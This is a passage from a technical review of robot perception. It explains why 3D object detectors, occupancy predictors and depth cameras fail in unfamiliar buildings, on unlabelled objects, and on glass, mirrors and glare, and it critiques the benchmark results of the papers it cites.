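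Merging matters much less for 3DETR, because its training discourages duplicate boxes. When Misra and colleagues turned merging off, 3DETR's average precision fell from 62.7 to 59.5, while VoteNet's fell from 60.4 to 10.7. VoteNet's drop overstates the harm to a robot, because average precision counts every duplicate as an error, but a second box over floor already marked as occupied makes no difference to a planner. Keeping both of the stool's boxes would have covered its legs, but keeping duplicates throughout the room would have made other obstacles thicker.

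### How training suppresses unlisted objects

A detector may draw no box around an object because its shape is unusual, or because the detector was trained to treat it as background. The second reason applies to many obstacles that appear in the training rooms but belong to categories that aren't on the detector's list.

In VoteNet, a box proposal is a positive example if its votes lie within 0.3 metres of a labelled object's centre, and a negative example if they lie more than 0.6 metres from every such centre. Proposals in between aren't used to train the confidence score. If a vacuum cleaner stands in the middle of a training room and the category list doesn't include vacuum cleaners, any proposal on it is a negative example, even if the box fits perfectly.

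3DETR's training has a similar effect, but through a different mechanism. It pairs each labelled object with one predicted box and assigns all other predictions to a "background" category. Because the vacuum cleaner is unlabelled, training raises the background probability of even a well-fitting box around it. Misra and colleagues gave background errors a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for errors on real categories, which weakens this effect but does not reverse it.

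Training can also lead VoteNet to group an unlisted object with its neighbour. Qi and colleagues explain that one of their training terms encourages points near a labelled object to vote for that object's centre, including points that aren't part of it. Points on a bag beside a chair may therefore vote for the chair's centre, although the chair's labelled box doesn't include the bag.

A few missing labels seem to do less harm than a missing category. Qi and colleagues show a test scene in which VoteNet found more chairs than the annotators had labelled. It could do this because it had learned from thousands of labelled chairs, but a model has no labelled examples to learn from when a category is left out.

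The test without categories in *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* measures how much this matters. Besides the cross-dataset results given earlier, the paper reports recall within each dataset, separately for the ten categories labeled in training and for others that were not (36 in SUN RGB-D and 50 in ScanNet). The last row shows OP3Det, the paper's own detector.

| Detector | SUN RGB-D, labelled categories | SUN RGB-D, unlabelled categories | ScanNet, labelled categories | ScanNet, unlabelled categories |
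|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteNet | 79.1 | 33.7 | 56.1 | 35.3 |
| Group-Free | 78.7 | 41.8 | 51.8 | 32.1 |
| FCAF3D | 92.7 | 65.3 | 83.2 | 61.7 |
| TR3D | 91.9 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 47.1 |
| Uni3DETR | 91.6 | 51.8 | 80.1 | 54.6 |
| OP3Det | 93.1 | 78.8 | 87.3 | 79.9 |

The five conventional detectors found a smaller share of objects in the unlabelled categories than in the labelled ones, by 20 to 45 percentage points. Naming errors can't explain this gap, because the detectors had only one class to assign. A change of sensor or building can't explain it either. But suppression may not account for the whole gap, because rarer objects may also be smaller or harder to recognize. The detector's design also matters. After training with the same labelled categories, FCAF3D found almost twice as many of SUN RGB-D's unlabelled objects as VoteNet did.

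Recall also doesn't reflect how little confidence the detectors had in these boxes. On SUN RGB-D's unlabelled categories, FCAF3D had a recall of 65.3 but an average precision of only 3.4, and VoteNet's average precision was 2.0. These precision figures are somewhat too low, because a box on a real object counts as an error if no annotator labelled that object. Still, they suggest that many of the correct boxes rank below a large number of wrong ones. A robot with a strict confidence threshold would discard many of the boxes that count towards recall.

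### Labels for objects that nobody labelled

OP3Det creates the missing labels using the Segment Anything Model, which outlines regions in a photograph without naming them. A regular grid of 64 by 64 starting points produces many outlines, but these often cover only fragments, such as a cushion or part of a desk. OP3Det therefore selects the starting points most likely to lie on an object and uses the depth data to drop others close to them in 3D. It repeats this with cutoff distances of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 metres, because a short distance leaves too many fragments and a long one loses small objects.

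A second image model, trained to find whole objects of any kind, then adjusts the outlines and removes doubtful ones. For each remaining object, OP3Det collects the 3D points that fall inside the image box around its outline, clusters them and draws a 3D box around the cluster. The detector trains on these boxes and the human labels. Once trained, it runs without either image model but still uses a colour image with the point cloud.

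The most direct evidence that missing labels cause missed objects comes from separating the effect of the labels from that of the images. On SUN RGB-D's unlabelled categories, the basic detector had a recall of 54.2. Adding the raw output of the Segment Anything Model as labels lowered this to 50.0, and recall on the ten labelled categories fell from 92.3 to 81.6, presumably because the detector learned to box fragments. With the cleaned-up labels, recall on the unlabelled categories rose to 69.2. That version used only point clouds, so the objects were already visible in the data, and the detector needed labels to learn to box them.

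Adding colour images raised recall to 78.8, but only with a component that adjusts for each scene how much the model relies on the image, the point cloud or a mixture of both. Joining image features to point features without that component lowered recall to 66.0.

Even the complete system missed about a fifth of the objects in unlabelled categories. The test also covers only categories SUN RGB-D's and ScanNet's annotators named and boxed, so it provides little evidence about the kinds of object they left out.

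### Moving to another dataset

OP3Det also transferred better between datasets than the conventional detectors. When trained on ScanNet and tested on SUN RGB-D, it had a recall of 73.1, compared with 59.3 for FCAF3D, the best of the conventional detectors. With the datasets swapped, OP3Det's recall was 77.9, compared with 47.7 for FCAF3D.

Across all objects, OP3Det's result is below its score within a single dataset by 5.3 points on ScanNet and 16.6 on SUN RGB-D. The paper describes the gap as only 2 per cent, which matches only a comparison of the 77.9 with OP3Det's 79.9 on ScanNet's unlabelled categories, and those two scores cover different sets of objects.

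The paper attributes much of the other detectors' loss to point-based backbones. According to the paper, these backbones come to depend on the geometry of one dataset because they extract features directly from individual points. This explanation is plausible for VoteNet, whose backbone describes each point by its neighbours within fixed distances of 0.2 to 1.2 metres. Misra and colleagues note that such distances required careful tuning. When half of a chair is missing from the scan, the same distances enclose a different set of points. Voxel-based detectors such as FCAF3D first sort the points into small cubes.

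The recall losses reported earlier support this explanation in only one direction. From ScanNet to SUN RGB-D, the two point-based detectors, VoteNet and Group-Free, lost 49 and 41 per cent of their recall, while the three voxel-based ones lost 31 to 38 per cent. In the opposite direction, Group-Free lost only 4 per cent and the voxel-based FCAF3D lost 33. The detectors also differ in more than their backbones, and the paper doesn't test the same detector with both kinds. A point-based backbone may make the loss worse, but using a voxel-based one doesn't prevent it.

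### Does a robot need to know what the object is?

A robot that only has to avoid obstacles could do without categories, since it will steer around a stool whether the stool is labeled "chair" or "table". This is a good objection to judging a robot's detector by mAP.

Qi and colleagues used VoteNet to propose 1,000 boxes per scene in SUN RGB-D, for objects in familiar categories. The boxes found 78.7 per cent of the objects when each box counted only for its highest-scoring category, and 87.7 per cent when it could count for any category. Wrong names therefore accounted for 9 of the 21 percentage points that VoteNet missed. The other 12 points were objects without a well-placed box, even with far more boxes than a robot could use.

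More of the errors remain a problem when the objects are unfamiliar. All the recall figures for OP3Det and its rivals ignore the category, so the objects missed in those tests had either no box or a badly fitting one. Undersized boxes are also a problem. When OP3Det moved from ScanNet to SUN RGB-D, its recall was 73.1 at an IoU of 0.25 but only 10.7 at 0.5, so many of its boxes fit loosely, though some of those will be too large and therefore safe. OP3Det's generated labels may also encourage undersized boxes, because they enclose only the points that the camera measured.

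A robot could instead skip the detector and mark every measured point as occupied. If the camera measures the stool's legs, they would then appear on the map even if the detector would have missed them or boxed them wrongly. For the visible parts of an obstacle, this is an advantage over the quadruped's map, which marks obstacles only with boxes. A robot could also use both, with the detector filling in parts that the camera hasn't seen. Even then, raw points can't mark a leg too thin for the depth sensor to register or a glass surface that returns no usable depth.

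## Why occupancy predictors fail in new buildings

Many occupancy predictors use a colour image to label every voxel in front of the camera, so they can mark a table leg that a depth sensor missed. A single image doesn't contain the distance to each surface or what lies behind it, so the model must estimate both from what it learned in its training rooms.

### From pixels to voxels

A network first converts the image into features, lists of numbers that describe the colours, edges and textures around each point. The next step, called lifting, moves these features into the voxel grid. *OneOcc* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common method for this on a walking robot with a panoramic camera. The model calculates where the centre of each voxel would appear in the image and copies the features from there into the voxel.

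All the voxels along one line of sight appear at the same place in the image. If that place shows a sofa cushion 2 metres away, the empty voxel at 1 metre and the hidden one at 3 metres receive the same features as the voxel that contains the cushion. A second network, which processes the whole 3D grid, must then use patterns from the training rooms to predict which voxels are occupied.

Other predictors estimate distance first. *OVM-Occ* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network that estimates depth from a single image. Along each line of sight, it places eight soft-edged blobs, called Gaussians, beginning at the estimated surface, and marks the voxels they cover as occupied. Its IoU on Occ-ScanNet was 60.10 with eight blobs per line and 58.99 with one. Because the extra blobs add little, most of the geometric score seems to depend on the estimated distance to the surface.

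### Filling in hidden space

A cabinet 0.8 metres wide, 0.48 metres deep and 1.6 metres tall is 10 by 6 by 20 voxels, or 1,200 in total, when each voxel is 8 centimetres across. A camera facing the cabinet sees only the 200 voxels on the front. If the training labels treat the cabinet as solid, the model has to fill in the other 1,000.

An occupancy predictor can learn to fill in space that the camera couldn't see because its training labels include that space. In Occ-ScanNet, according to *Monocular Occupancy Prediction for Scalable Indoor Scenes*, each voxel has the label of the nearest voxel in CompleteScanNet, a version of ScanNet with the missing geometry filled in. Training therefore penalizes a model that leaves the back of a cabinet empty. The model gradually learns that cabinets are about half a metre deep, that sofas often have a wall behind them, and that the floor continues under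 a bed.

These regularities describe the training rooms, and nothing in the image guarantees that they hold elsewhere. Library shelves can look much like a bookcase in a flat, but they may have an aisle behind them instead of a wall, perhaps with a trolley left in it. The two rooms could produce the same photograph, and the model would then give the same output for both, based on whatever most often stood behind such shelves in training. Its prediction about the hidden space can therefore be wrong even when the visible part of the room looks entirely familiar.

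If the model wrongly marks an aisle as occupied, the robot loses a route. If the model instead leaves a trolley's voxels empty and the planner treats predicted free space as measured, the robot fails to detect the trolley. Calibrated scene completion, covered in a later section, is meant to measure how uncertain these predictions are.

*From Visual Geometry Evidence to Embodied Semantic Occupancy Memory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GEM-Occ, a mapping system that handles hidden space more cautiously. It marks space as free only along each line of sight, up to the predicted surface. Space behind the surface stays unknown without other evidence. This keeps guesses about hidden space out of the free-space map, but the map still depends on the predicted distance. If the model places a chair too far away, the system marks space the real chair occupies as free.

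### How a new camera shifts every obstacle

A change of camera can cause exactly that error. In a pinhole camera, the simplest model of a lens, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* has an image height of

*h* = *f* × *H* / *Z*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A chair 0.9 metres tall and 2.0 metres away is 225 pixels tall in a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels. In a camera with a focal length of 400 pixels, it is 180 pixels tall.

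Suppose a model has learned from the first camera how distance relates to the size of a chair in the image. When it receives the 180-pixel chair from the second camera, it estimates the distance as 500 × 0.9 / 180, or 2.5 metres. In general,

estimated distance = true distance × training focal length / actual focal length.

A focal length 20 per cent shorter therefore moves the chair's predicted position back by 0.5 metres, about six voxels. If the chair is 0.6 metres deep, its predicted and true positions overlap by only 0.1 metres. The error is proportional to distance, so it is 1 metre for an obstacle 4 metres away and 0.2 metres for one 0.8 metres away.

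A focal length shorter than in training, which gives a wider view, is more dangerous than a longer one. If the focal length were 20 per cent longer than in training, the chair would appear to be 1.67 metres away, and the robot would stop early or avoid a gap it could fit through.

The shift also affects floors. If the software calculates each pixel's direction with the new camera's correct focal length, but the distances are 25 per cent too long, the whole predicted room expands by 25 per cent around the camera. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor, the predicted floor is 0.375 metres too low, which is almost five voxels and enough to miss a thin layer of floor voxels completely.

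These figures apply to a model that relies entirely on its training camera. Real models may use other cues, and some general-purpose depth models can adjust for different cameras. Even so, small depth errors can reduce accuracy considerably. Zhu and colleagues added random errors to the depth in GEM-Occ's maps of Matterport3D, a dataset of scanned buildings they had also used to train the model. Errors with a standard deviation of 5 per cent lowered its IoU from 53.80 to 44.64, and errors of 10 per cent lowered it to 39.22. A wrong focal length is likely to be worse than random noise of the same size, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, so extra views can't average it out.

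Errors in the camera's direction also misplace the features. A 5-degree camera rotation that the software didn't account for lowered GEM-Occ's IoU to 47.29. That rotation shifts an obstacle 2 metres away sideways by about 0.17 metres, or two voxels. Shi and colleagues argue that the jolts of a walking robot harm lifting more than they harm image feature extraction, so their model learns to correct the image coordinates before lifting.

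### The test on Replica

*FreeOcc* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether occupancy predictors trained on ScanNet work in eight Replica scenes without further training. It combined each model's predictions from a video into one map of the whole scene, then compared that map with ReplicaOcc, the paper's own test set of voxel labels.

Of the trained models, EmbodiedOcc performed best on ScanNet. It learned from voxel labels, as *EmbodiedOcc (2024)* describes, while GaussianOcc and GaussTR learned without voxel labels from images with known camera positions.

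Jiang and colleagues propose FreeOcc, a system with no network trained to predict occupancy. It first runs SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which tracks points through a video to calculate the camera's path and the points' positions. FreeOcc then places Gaussians at those points, attaches category information from an image model, and marks the voxels that the Gaussians cover. One version uses only colour video, and another adds a depth camera.

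| Model | IoU, ScanNet → Replica | mIoU, ScanNet → Replica |
|---|---|---|
| EmbodiedOcc | 51.52 → 22.91 | 42.53 → 0.00 |
| GaussianOcc | 10.17 → 8.71 | 4.34 → 0.00 |
| GaussTR | 15.63 → 15.01 | 4.95 → 0.01 |
| FreeOcc, colour video | 31.29 → 46.81 | 13.86 → 16.93 |
| FreeOcc, with depth camera | 34.40 → 55.65 | 15.84 → 20.90 |

From ScanNet to Replica, EmbodiedOcc lost 56 per cent of its geometric score and all of its category score. Assuming its predicted and true volumes were equal in size, it found about 68 per cent of the occupied voxels on ScanNet and 37 per cent on Replica. Jiang and colleagues describe the trained models' Replica maps as incomplete or almost empty. Such gaps are dangerous because a robot may collide with objects missing from its map.

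GaussTR's IoU hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that its geometry transfers well. Its IoU was already low, at 15.63, so it had little room to fall. IoU also rarely falls to zero, because even a badly placed map overlaps some real obstacles by chance.

The mIoU figures cover 11 categories on ScanNet but only eight on Replica. Over the same eight categories, FreeOcc's colour version scored 16.80 on ScanNet, about the same as on Replica, so the apparent improvement in the table comes from the change of categories. EmbodiedOcc averaged 43.1 on ScanNet over those eight, so the change doesn't explain its steep drop on Replica.

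Jiang and colleagues say the trained models fail because Replica's rooms look different from ScanNet's and because the models have adapted too closely to ScanNet's cameras and scale. They conclude that FreeOcc generalizes in a way that learning-based methods cannot. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them separately, for example by changing only the focal length of familiar images.

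### How much the collapse proves

EmbodiedOcc's IoU scores of 0.00 for walls and floors are suspiciously low. Suppose walls make up 40 per cent of the occupied volume and EmbodiedOcc found 37 per cent of the occupied voxels. If it had labelled the voxels it marked as occupied at random from its 11 categories, its IoU for walls would have been almost 3 per cent.

A wrong scale could produce a score of zero for floors, as the calculation above shows, but not for sofas. A sofa 2 metres wide, 0.9 metres deep and 0.8 metres high, standing 2 metres from the camera, would have an IoU of about 13 per cent with a copy enlarged by 25 per cent around the camera. EmbodiedOcc's score for sofas was 0.01 per cent, so something else must have put almost every voxel in the wrong category.

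The unfamiliar images may have led the network to label nearly everything as "objects" or "furniture", which the Replica test doesn't score. A mistake in converting the predictions, such as mismatched category numbers, could have the same effect. Such mistakes are easy to make because datasets use different formats. For example, NYUv2 stores its scenes as 240 by 144 by 240 voxels, with height second, while Occ-ScanNet uses 60 by 60 by 36, with height third.

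FreeOcc's reasonable scores for walls show that the Replica labels are usable. But all three trained models failed, and all three went through the same conversion software, so either a fault in that software or the paper's explanation could account for the result. Jiang and colleagues could distinguish between the two by running the software on ScanNet and checking that EmbodiedOcc still scores about 51.5, the figure their comparison takes from earlier publications.

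FreeOcc also has trouble with the labels. Even with a depth camera, its score for floors fell from 26.46 on ScanNet to 8.60 on Replica, and its score for windows fell from 15.15 to 0.02. A depth camera that can locate walls should also locate a floor, so the labels are the more likely cause. ReplicaOcc has 44 categories, and a separate label for, say, rugs or blinds would remove many voxels from "floor" or "window".

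The comparison also treats scale unequally. Colour video from one moving camera reveals the shape of a room but not its size, because a doll's house filmed along a proportionally shorter path produces the same images. Jiang and colleagues therefore resize FreeOcc's finished map until its camera path matches the true one. This removes any overall scale error from FreeOcc's score but not from the trained models' scores. A robot in a new building would need another source of scale, such as measurements from its wheels or a depth camera.

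The trained models had an advantage of their own, because they received the true camera positions while FreeOcc had to estimate them. With true positions, the depth-camera version of FreeOcc improved from 34.40 to 45.06 on ScanNet. This advantage does not neatly offset FreeOcc's, because a wrong scale displaces every surface a trained model predicts, even when the camera position is exact.

The labeling method also suits FreeOcc. Jiang and colleagues calculated the labels from the depth images in the Replica videos and excluded voxels not visible in any frame. The test therefore measures how well a system maps visible surfaces, which is all FreeOcc is designed to do, and does not score the hidden space that EmbodiedOcc was trained to fill. The depth-camera version of FreeOcc also takes as input the same kind of depth data that produced the labels.

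Zhu and colleagues ran FreeOcc on their own benchmark, where it scored much lower than its 46.81 on Replica. Its IoU was 30.21 in rooms from ScanNet and ScanNet++, a newer collection of room scans, and 28.92 in the buildings of Matterport3D. FreeOcc needs no occupancy training on any of these datasets, so it appears to score steadily around 30 in new buildings, and Replica appears to be unusually easy.

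EmbodiedOcc, adapted to the same benchmark, scored 45.12 and 44.92. These results show that another group could adapt EmbodiedOcc to a new benchmark and get an mIoU of about 40. They don't contradict its sharp drop on Replica, because Zhu and colleagues trained their own building-level model on Matterport3D and say that the experiments don't establish zero-shot transfer to panoramic images.

FreeOcc is "training-free" only in the sense that it has no network trained to turn images into occupied voxels. It still uses a pre-trained network to match points between frames, and pre-trained image and language models to label what the images show. Its advantage on Replica suggests that comparing several views of a surface transfers better than estimating distance from the surface's appearance in one image. It doesn't show that learned models can't transfer, because FreeOcc relies on them too.

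### Separating lost geometry from lost categories

IoU again matters more than mIoU for avoiding obstacles, and the two can change independently. When Jiang and colleagues replaced FreeOcc's image model with one trained on a fixed list of categories, the system's mIoU on ScanNet rose from 15.84 to 20.42 while its IoU stayed at 34.4.

Category scores also depend on how researchers make the labels. Jiang and colleagues show a ScanNet scene in which a window's voxels are labeled "wall" and a chair's are labeled "floor". EmbodiedOcc scored 22.7 for ceilings on the original whole-room benchmark and 52.21 on the one by Zhu and colleagues, which has new labels and extra rooms, even though its overall IoU was lower there. When a model scores lower on a category in a different dataset, part of the drop may therefore come from the labels.

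For these reasons, EmbodiedOcc's drop from 51.52 to 22.91 IoU is the more believable result and the more useful one for navigation. The drop is similar in size to that of 3D object detectors between datasets, but it comes from one run on eight scenes.

No other zero-shot test between indoor occupancy datasets seems to be available. *Monocular Occupancy Prediction for Scalable Indoor Scenes* trains on NYUv2 and Occ-ScanNet separately. *OccAnyScene (2026)* calls its model "cross-scene" because it is trained jointly on Occ-ScanNet and a driving dataset, which is different from testing a model in an unseen building.

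In *Beyond Isolated Objects (2026)*, a model for naming objects in 3D scenes was trained only on ScanNet and outperformed comparable models on ScanNet++ without further training. The paper also reports better results for rare categories on Replica. Naming objects is easier than predicting occupancy from one image, but the result is some evidence that a model can keep part of its knowledge of categories when it moves from ScanNet to Replica.

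Outdoor simulations allow a cleaner comparison because they can change the place while keeping the camera and labels the same. Shi and colleagues simulated a person walking through 16 city maps with a panoramic camera. OneOcc reached an mIoU of 37.29 when the test scenes came from the same maps as the training scenes, and 32.23 when four maps were held out for testing. The best competing scores were 33.46 and 24.15, respectively.

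The losses are 14 and 28 per cent, far smaller than on Replica. Results from simulated streets are weak evidence about real corridors, and the paper's main scores combine geometry with categories. Still, these models did not collapse when only the place was unfamiliar, which suggests that the change of camera, image style or labels caused much of the loss on Replica.

*O3N* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of change, new category names, by withholding some categories during training and then prompting the model with their names. On images from a real four-legged robot on a campus, the model's mIoU was 21.16 for the withheld categories and 16.54 overall. The withheld categories must have been easier than the rest, so the result doesn't show that the model handles rare obstacles well.

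### What a little local training recovers

Yu and colleagues tested a milder version of the move from ScanNet to Replica, allowing some training on Replica images. They compared their model with LegoOcc, the predictor from *Monocular Open Vocabulary Occupancy Prediction for Indoor Scenes*. Each cell gives IoU, then mIoU over 35 categories.

| Training | LegoOcc | OVM-Occ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 Replica images only | 62.85 / 9.27 | 64.21 / 14.62 |
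| ScanNet, then 100 Replica images | 47.76 / 8.12 | 50.09 / 14.44 |
| ScanNet, then 1,100 Replica images | 73.65 / 14.90 | 77.88 / 23.28 |

After training on ScanNet and 100 Replica images, OVM-Occ named categories about as well as a version trained only on 1,100 Replica images, but its geometry was still 14 points worse. ScanNet training evidently helps in Replica, since it added almost 14 points of IoU when both versions had 1,100 Replica images. However, the model needed more than 100 Replica images to adapt its geometry.

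Replica has few rooms, so the test images may resemble the training images more closely than images from a new building would. The scores also aren't directly comparable with those on ReplicaOcc, where the models had to map whole scenes.

Yu and colleagues collected 3,260 images from a wheeled humanoid robot, the AgiBot G2, in five indoor scenes and fine-tuned two ScanNet-trained models, LegoOcc and OVM-Occ, on them. The models had been almost equal on Occ-ScanNet, with IoUs of 59.50 for LegoOcc and 60.10 for OVM-Occ. On the robot's images, LegoOcc scored 22.14 and OVM-Occ scored 47.61.

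The gap may partly reflect how well Yu and colleagues tuned a competitor's model, as the two models were only 2 to 4 points apart after fine-tuning on Replica. OVM-Occ itself had trouble with things people leave on floors, scoring 12.09 for bags and 12.71 for boxes. The two models' geometric scores on ScanNet gave almost no reason to expect such different results on the robot.

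## How unfamiliar surfaces, colours and lighting mislead perception

The two predictors that Yu and colleagues ran on a humanoid robot's images had to estimate distance from how a room looked. A depth camera measures distance, but its measurement depends on how surfaces reflect light, so a glass door or a polished floor can give it a wrong distance or none. Appearance can therefore mislead a robot by corrupting the depth measurement or, even when the sensor data are accurate, by changing the features that a network calculates from them.

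### How depth cameras lose a surface

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions. For each small patch in the left image, software searches the right image for the same patch and measures how many pixels it has shifted sideways. This shift, the disparity, gives the distance:

*Z* = *f* × *B* / *d*,

where *f* is again the focal length, *B* the gap between the lenses and *d* the disparity. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, an object 2 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels, and one 4 metres away has 7.5. A matching error of one pixel can shift the nearer object by about 0.14 metres and the farther one by 0.6. A match to the wrong patch can put a surface almost anywhere.

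The search fails on a blank wall, where every patch looks like its neighbours. Projected-light cameras avoid this by shining an infrared pattern into the room. In a structured-light camera, a projector with a known pattern replaces one of the two lenses. The Intel RealSense D435, a common robot camera, keeps both lenses and uses its projector only to add texture for the matching. To make training data for *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026), Tan, Sun and colleagues imitated this process by rendering pairs of images of synthetic scenes covered in speckles and running an ordinary matching algorithm on them. The results had holes and errors like those of a real camera.

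The pattern helps only if enough of it reflects back to the lenses. Black materials can absorb too much of it, although none of the tests below measures them separately. A polished floor reflects the pattern away from the lenses. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) says this can leave a hole in the depth image, while light that bounces off several surfaces can cause a false match and a large error, or "spike". Sunlight can also saturate the infrared image.

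Glass lets much of the light through, so the camera may match details behind it. *MIR-Depth* (Fu, Shao and Xie, 2026) describes how, on transparent objects that a robot has to grasp, reflections leave gaps and refraction fills the object's outline with background depth. *When Depth Lies* (2026) adds that the appearance of the foreground and background can mix in stereo images, which makes the correct match ambiguous.

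A robot facing a mirror perceives the distance to the reflected room instead of the distance to the mirror. If the mirror is 1.5 metres in front of the robot and a wall is 3 metres behind the robot, the wall appears to be 6 metres ahead.

When a reading is missing, a cautious mapping system leaves the space unknown. A reading from behind a glass door is more dangerous, because many systems mark everything between the camera and the measured surface as free, including the space the door occupies. A reading that is too short creates an obstacle on the map where there is none.

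These errors also affect 3D object detectors. For a glass coffee table, VoteNet might get votes only from the legs and from the floor visible through the top.

### Glare on a working robot

Tsai measured how glare affects a wheeled robot with a D435 depth camera, using at least 20 runs per setting. The table gives results for a standard mapping method that uses the raw depth readings.

| Glare | Missing depth | Spikes | Depth error (root mean square) | Successful runs |
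|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.022 m | 100% |
| Mild | 18.5% | 9.4% | 0.185 m | 81.5% |
| Severe | 45.2% | 27.6% | 0.840 m | 28.6% |

Success was lowest, at 15.5 per cent, on glossy tiles lit by a window. It was 35.0 per cent in a corridor with a polished floor and 42.5 per cent beside glass walls and automatic doors. Under severe glare the robot made 6.84 emergency stops per 10 metres, compared with 0.12 without glare, as false obstacles built up in its map.

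The study's two map measures count false obstacles and lost free space, but not real obstacles missing from the map. The results therefore show that glare can immobilize a robot, but not how often it makes a robot treat glass as free space.

Tsai then trained a small network to rate the reliability of each depth pixel from 0 to 1, and excluded readings rated below 0.3 from the map. This raised success under severe glare from 28.6 to 91.4 per cent. However, the network's training and test recordings came from the same three indoor environments, so the result doesn't show that the method works in a new building. Discarding readings can also remove real obstacles from the map, and Tsai warns of this near large mirrors, wet floors and glass façades.

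To create the training ratings, Tsai compared depth readings from several viewpoints. Real stationary objects stay in place as the robot moves, while false depth from glare drifts. This check is unlikely to detect clear glass or flat mirrors, because a real wall seen through a window stays in place too, and the reflection of a stationary object also appears to stay in place.

*Less Than Meets the Eye* (Karim, Samin and colleagues, 2026) presents a basic model of a window pane in which a window and an open doorway produce identical image motion as the camera moves. Telling them apart requires another cue, such as a faint reflection in the pane.

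### Learned depth on glass and mirrors

A network that estimates depth from a colour image could infer a glass door from its frame and handle, even if no light returns from the glass itself. But its training data may not have taught it to do so. Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth*, point out that the depth values used for training often come from active sensors, which fail on transparent surfaces. Correct examples are therefore rare, and networks tend to give the distance to objects behind the glass.

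Their challenge used images 4,112 pixels wide and scored pixels on transparent and mirror surfaces separately from all others. Among methods that match two images, the entry that did best on transparent and mirror surfaces had a disparity error of more than 8 pixels on 14.2 per cent of those pixels and 3.3 per cent of the others. For CREStereo, the organizers' baseline, the figures were 35.4 and 4.6 per cent.

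Networks that used a single image did much better on these surfaces. The winning entry estimated distance to within 5 per cent of the true value for 87.7 per cent of the transparent and mirror pixels and 82.1 per cent of the other pixels. For ZoeDepth, the older network used as a baseline, the figures were 45.2 and 60.2 per cent. Networks seem able to learn to recognize glass from its appearance where matching fails.

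A robot in a new building would have a harder task than the entrants did. They could train on other scenes from the same dataset, and the organizers fitted the scale and offset of each single-image prediction to the true depth before scoring it.

Karim and colleagues tested twelve published depth networks without training them further. On 123 images of mirrors, the networks placed the surface behind the glass in 36.9 per cent of cases. On photographs of scenes with posters, printed sheets or monitors, the networks had larger errors inside the displayed picture than outside it in 33.4 per cent of cases. If a network's output includes the depth shown in a poster of a corridor, a robot using that output could plan a route into a wall.

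Moving the camera helps more with flat pictures than with clear glass, because a poster moves differently in the image than the real scene would. With one camera movement, Karim and colleagues' method reduced the networks' median surface error by 31.5 per cent.

Whole-image averages can hide these errors. If a pane of glass covers 1 per cent of the image and a network puts it at twice its true distance, the average error rises by only one percentage point. *OptiGeo* (2026) reports an average error of 1.46 per cent on ClearGrasp, a dataset of transparent objects, and treats glass and mirrors as local failures in an otherwise accurate scene. This is a reasonable description of the geometry, but the glass or mirror may be the obstacle to be avoided.

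In *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test, GlassRecon, from 917 indoor images. For each pane of glass, they marked points on its frame or another surface in the same plane, fitted a plane through them, and calculated where each line of sight crossed it. They classed an image as hard if its raw sensor depth had an average error above 3 per cent, which gave 316 hard images and 601 easy ones. The next table gives each method's average error over the whole image.

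| Method | Uses the sensor's depth | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric3Dv2 | No | 16.8% | 39.0% |
| UniDepthV2 | No | 20.4% | 49.6% |
| MoGe-2 | No | 22.9% | 26.2% |
| PriorDA | Yes | 3.7% | 38.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | Yes | 5.5% | 17.2% |

PriorDA refines a depth camera's readings using the colour image. It did best on the easy images, but its error was ten times as large on the hard ones, where it followed false readings too closely. MoGe-2, which does not use sensor depth, was almost as accurate on hard images as on easy ones, though its distances were often on the wrong scale. The scoring also favoured the two methods that use sensor depth, because the reference depth outside the glass came from the sensor.

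The method of Zheng and colleagues takes the shape of the scene from the colour image and only the scale from the sensor. A general depth network, Depth Anything 3, first predicts relative depth. The method then looks for a scale *s* and offset *t* that convert this prediction into metres:

corrected depth = *s* × predicted depth + *t*.

The patch method calculates candidate pairs of values from small patches of the image and keeps the pair that agrees best with the sensor's readings over the whole image. If most of those readings are good, they outweigh the ones on the glass. On the hard images, fitting all the pixels at once gave an error of 32.3 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent for the patch method.

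The vote can fail when false readings cover most of the image. This is a serious limitation for navigation, because a glass wall fills more of the view as the robot approaches it. The method also fails if the depth network predicts the depth of the background instead of the glass.

Zheng and colleagues also recorded a campus lobby with an iPhone and ran a path planner on two maps of it. The planner treated the glass doors as open space and routed the path through them on the map from raw depth, but avoided them on the corrected map. Although this was one recorded scene and no robot drove the route, it shows how a sensor failure becomes a misdetection.

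Another approach is to train a network to fill in the gaps in a depth camera's readings. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) explains that these gaps are concentrated on shiny, transparent and textureless surfaces, so they show where a network has to infer depth from the colour image. Tan and colleagues trained LingBot-Depth on about 3 million newly collected or simulated samples, as well as public datasets, and report that its depth maps are more accurate and complete than those from leading depth cameras.

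A false reading from behind a pane leaves no gap in the depth data. Tan and colleagues also used a stereo-matching network to produce the training depth for their own real scenes, and that network may make the same mistakes on glass. Tsai objects more broadly to filling in depth, because a plausible but wrong surface can be more dangerous to a robot than a gap marked as unreliable.

### Changing only the colours of a room

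A robot can also fail when its camera works properly and the obstacles haven't moved. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning* (Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by replacing a scene's floor and background with two uniform colours while keeping its geometry.

Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues trained a robot to reach a given point without a collision, using a colour camera, the goal's position and its own speed. A visual encoder turned each image into a list of numbers, and a small second network, the policy, turned those numbers into driving commands. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a policy for it by trial and error, mostly in one simulated photo studio. They repeated the training five times and tested each resulting policy over 100 episodes per environment.

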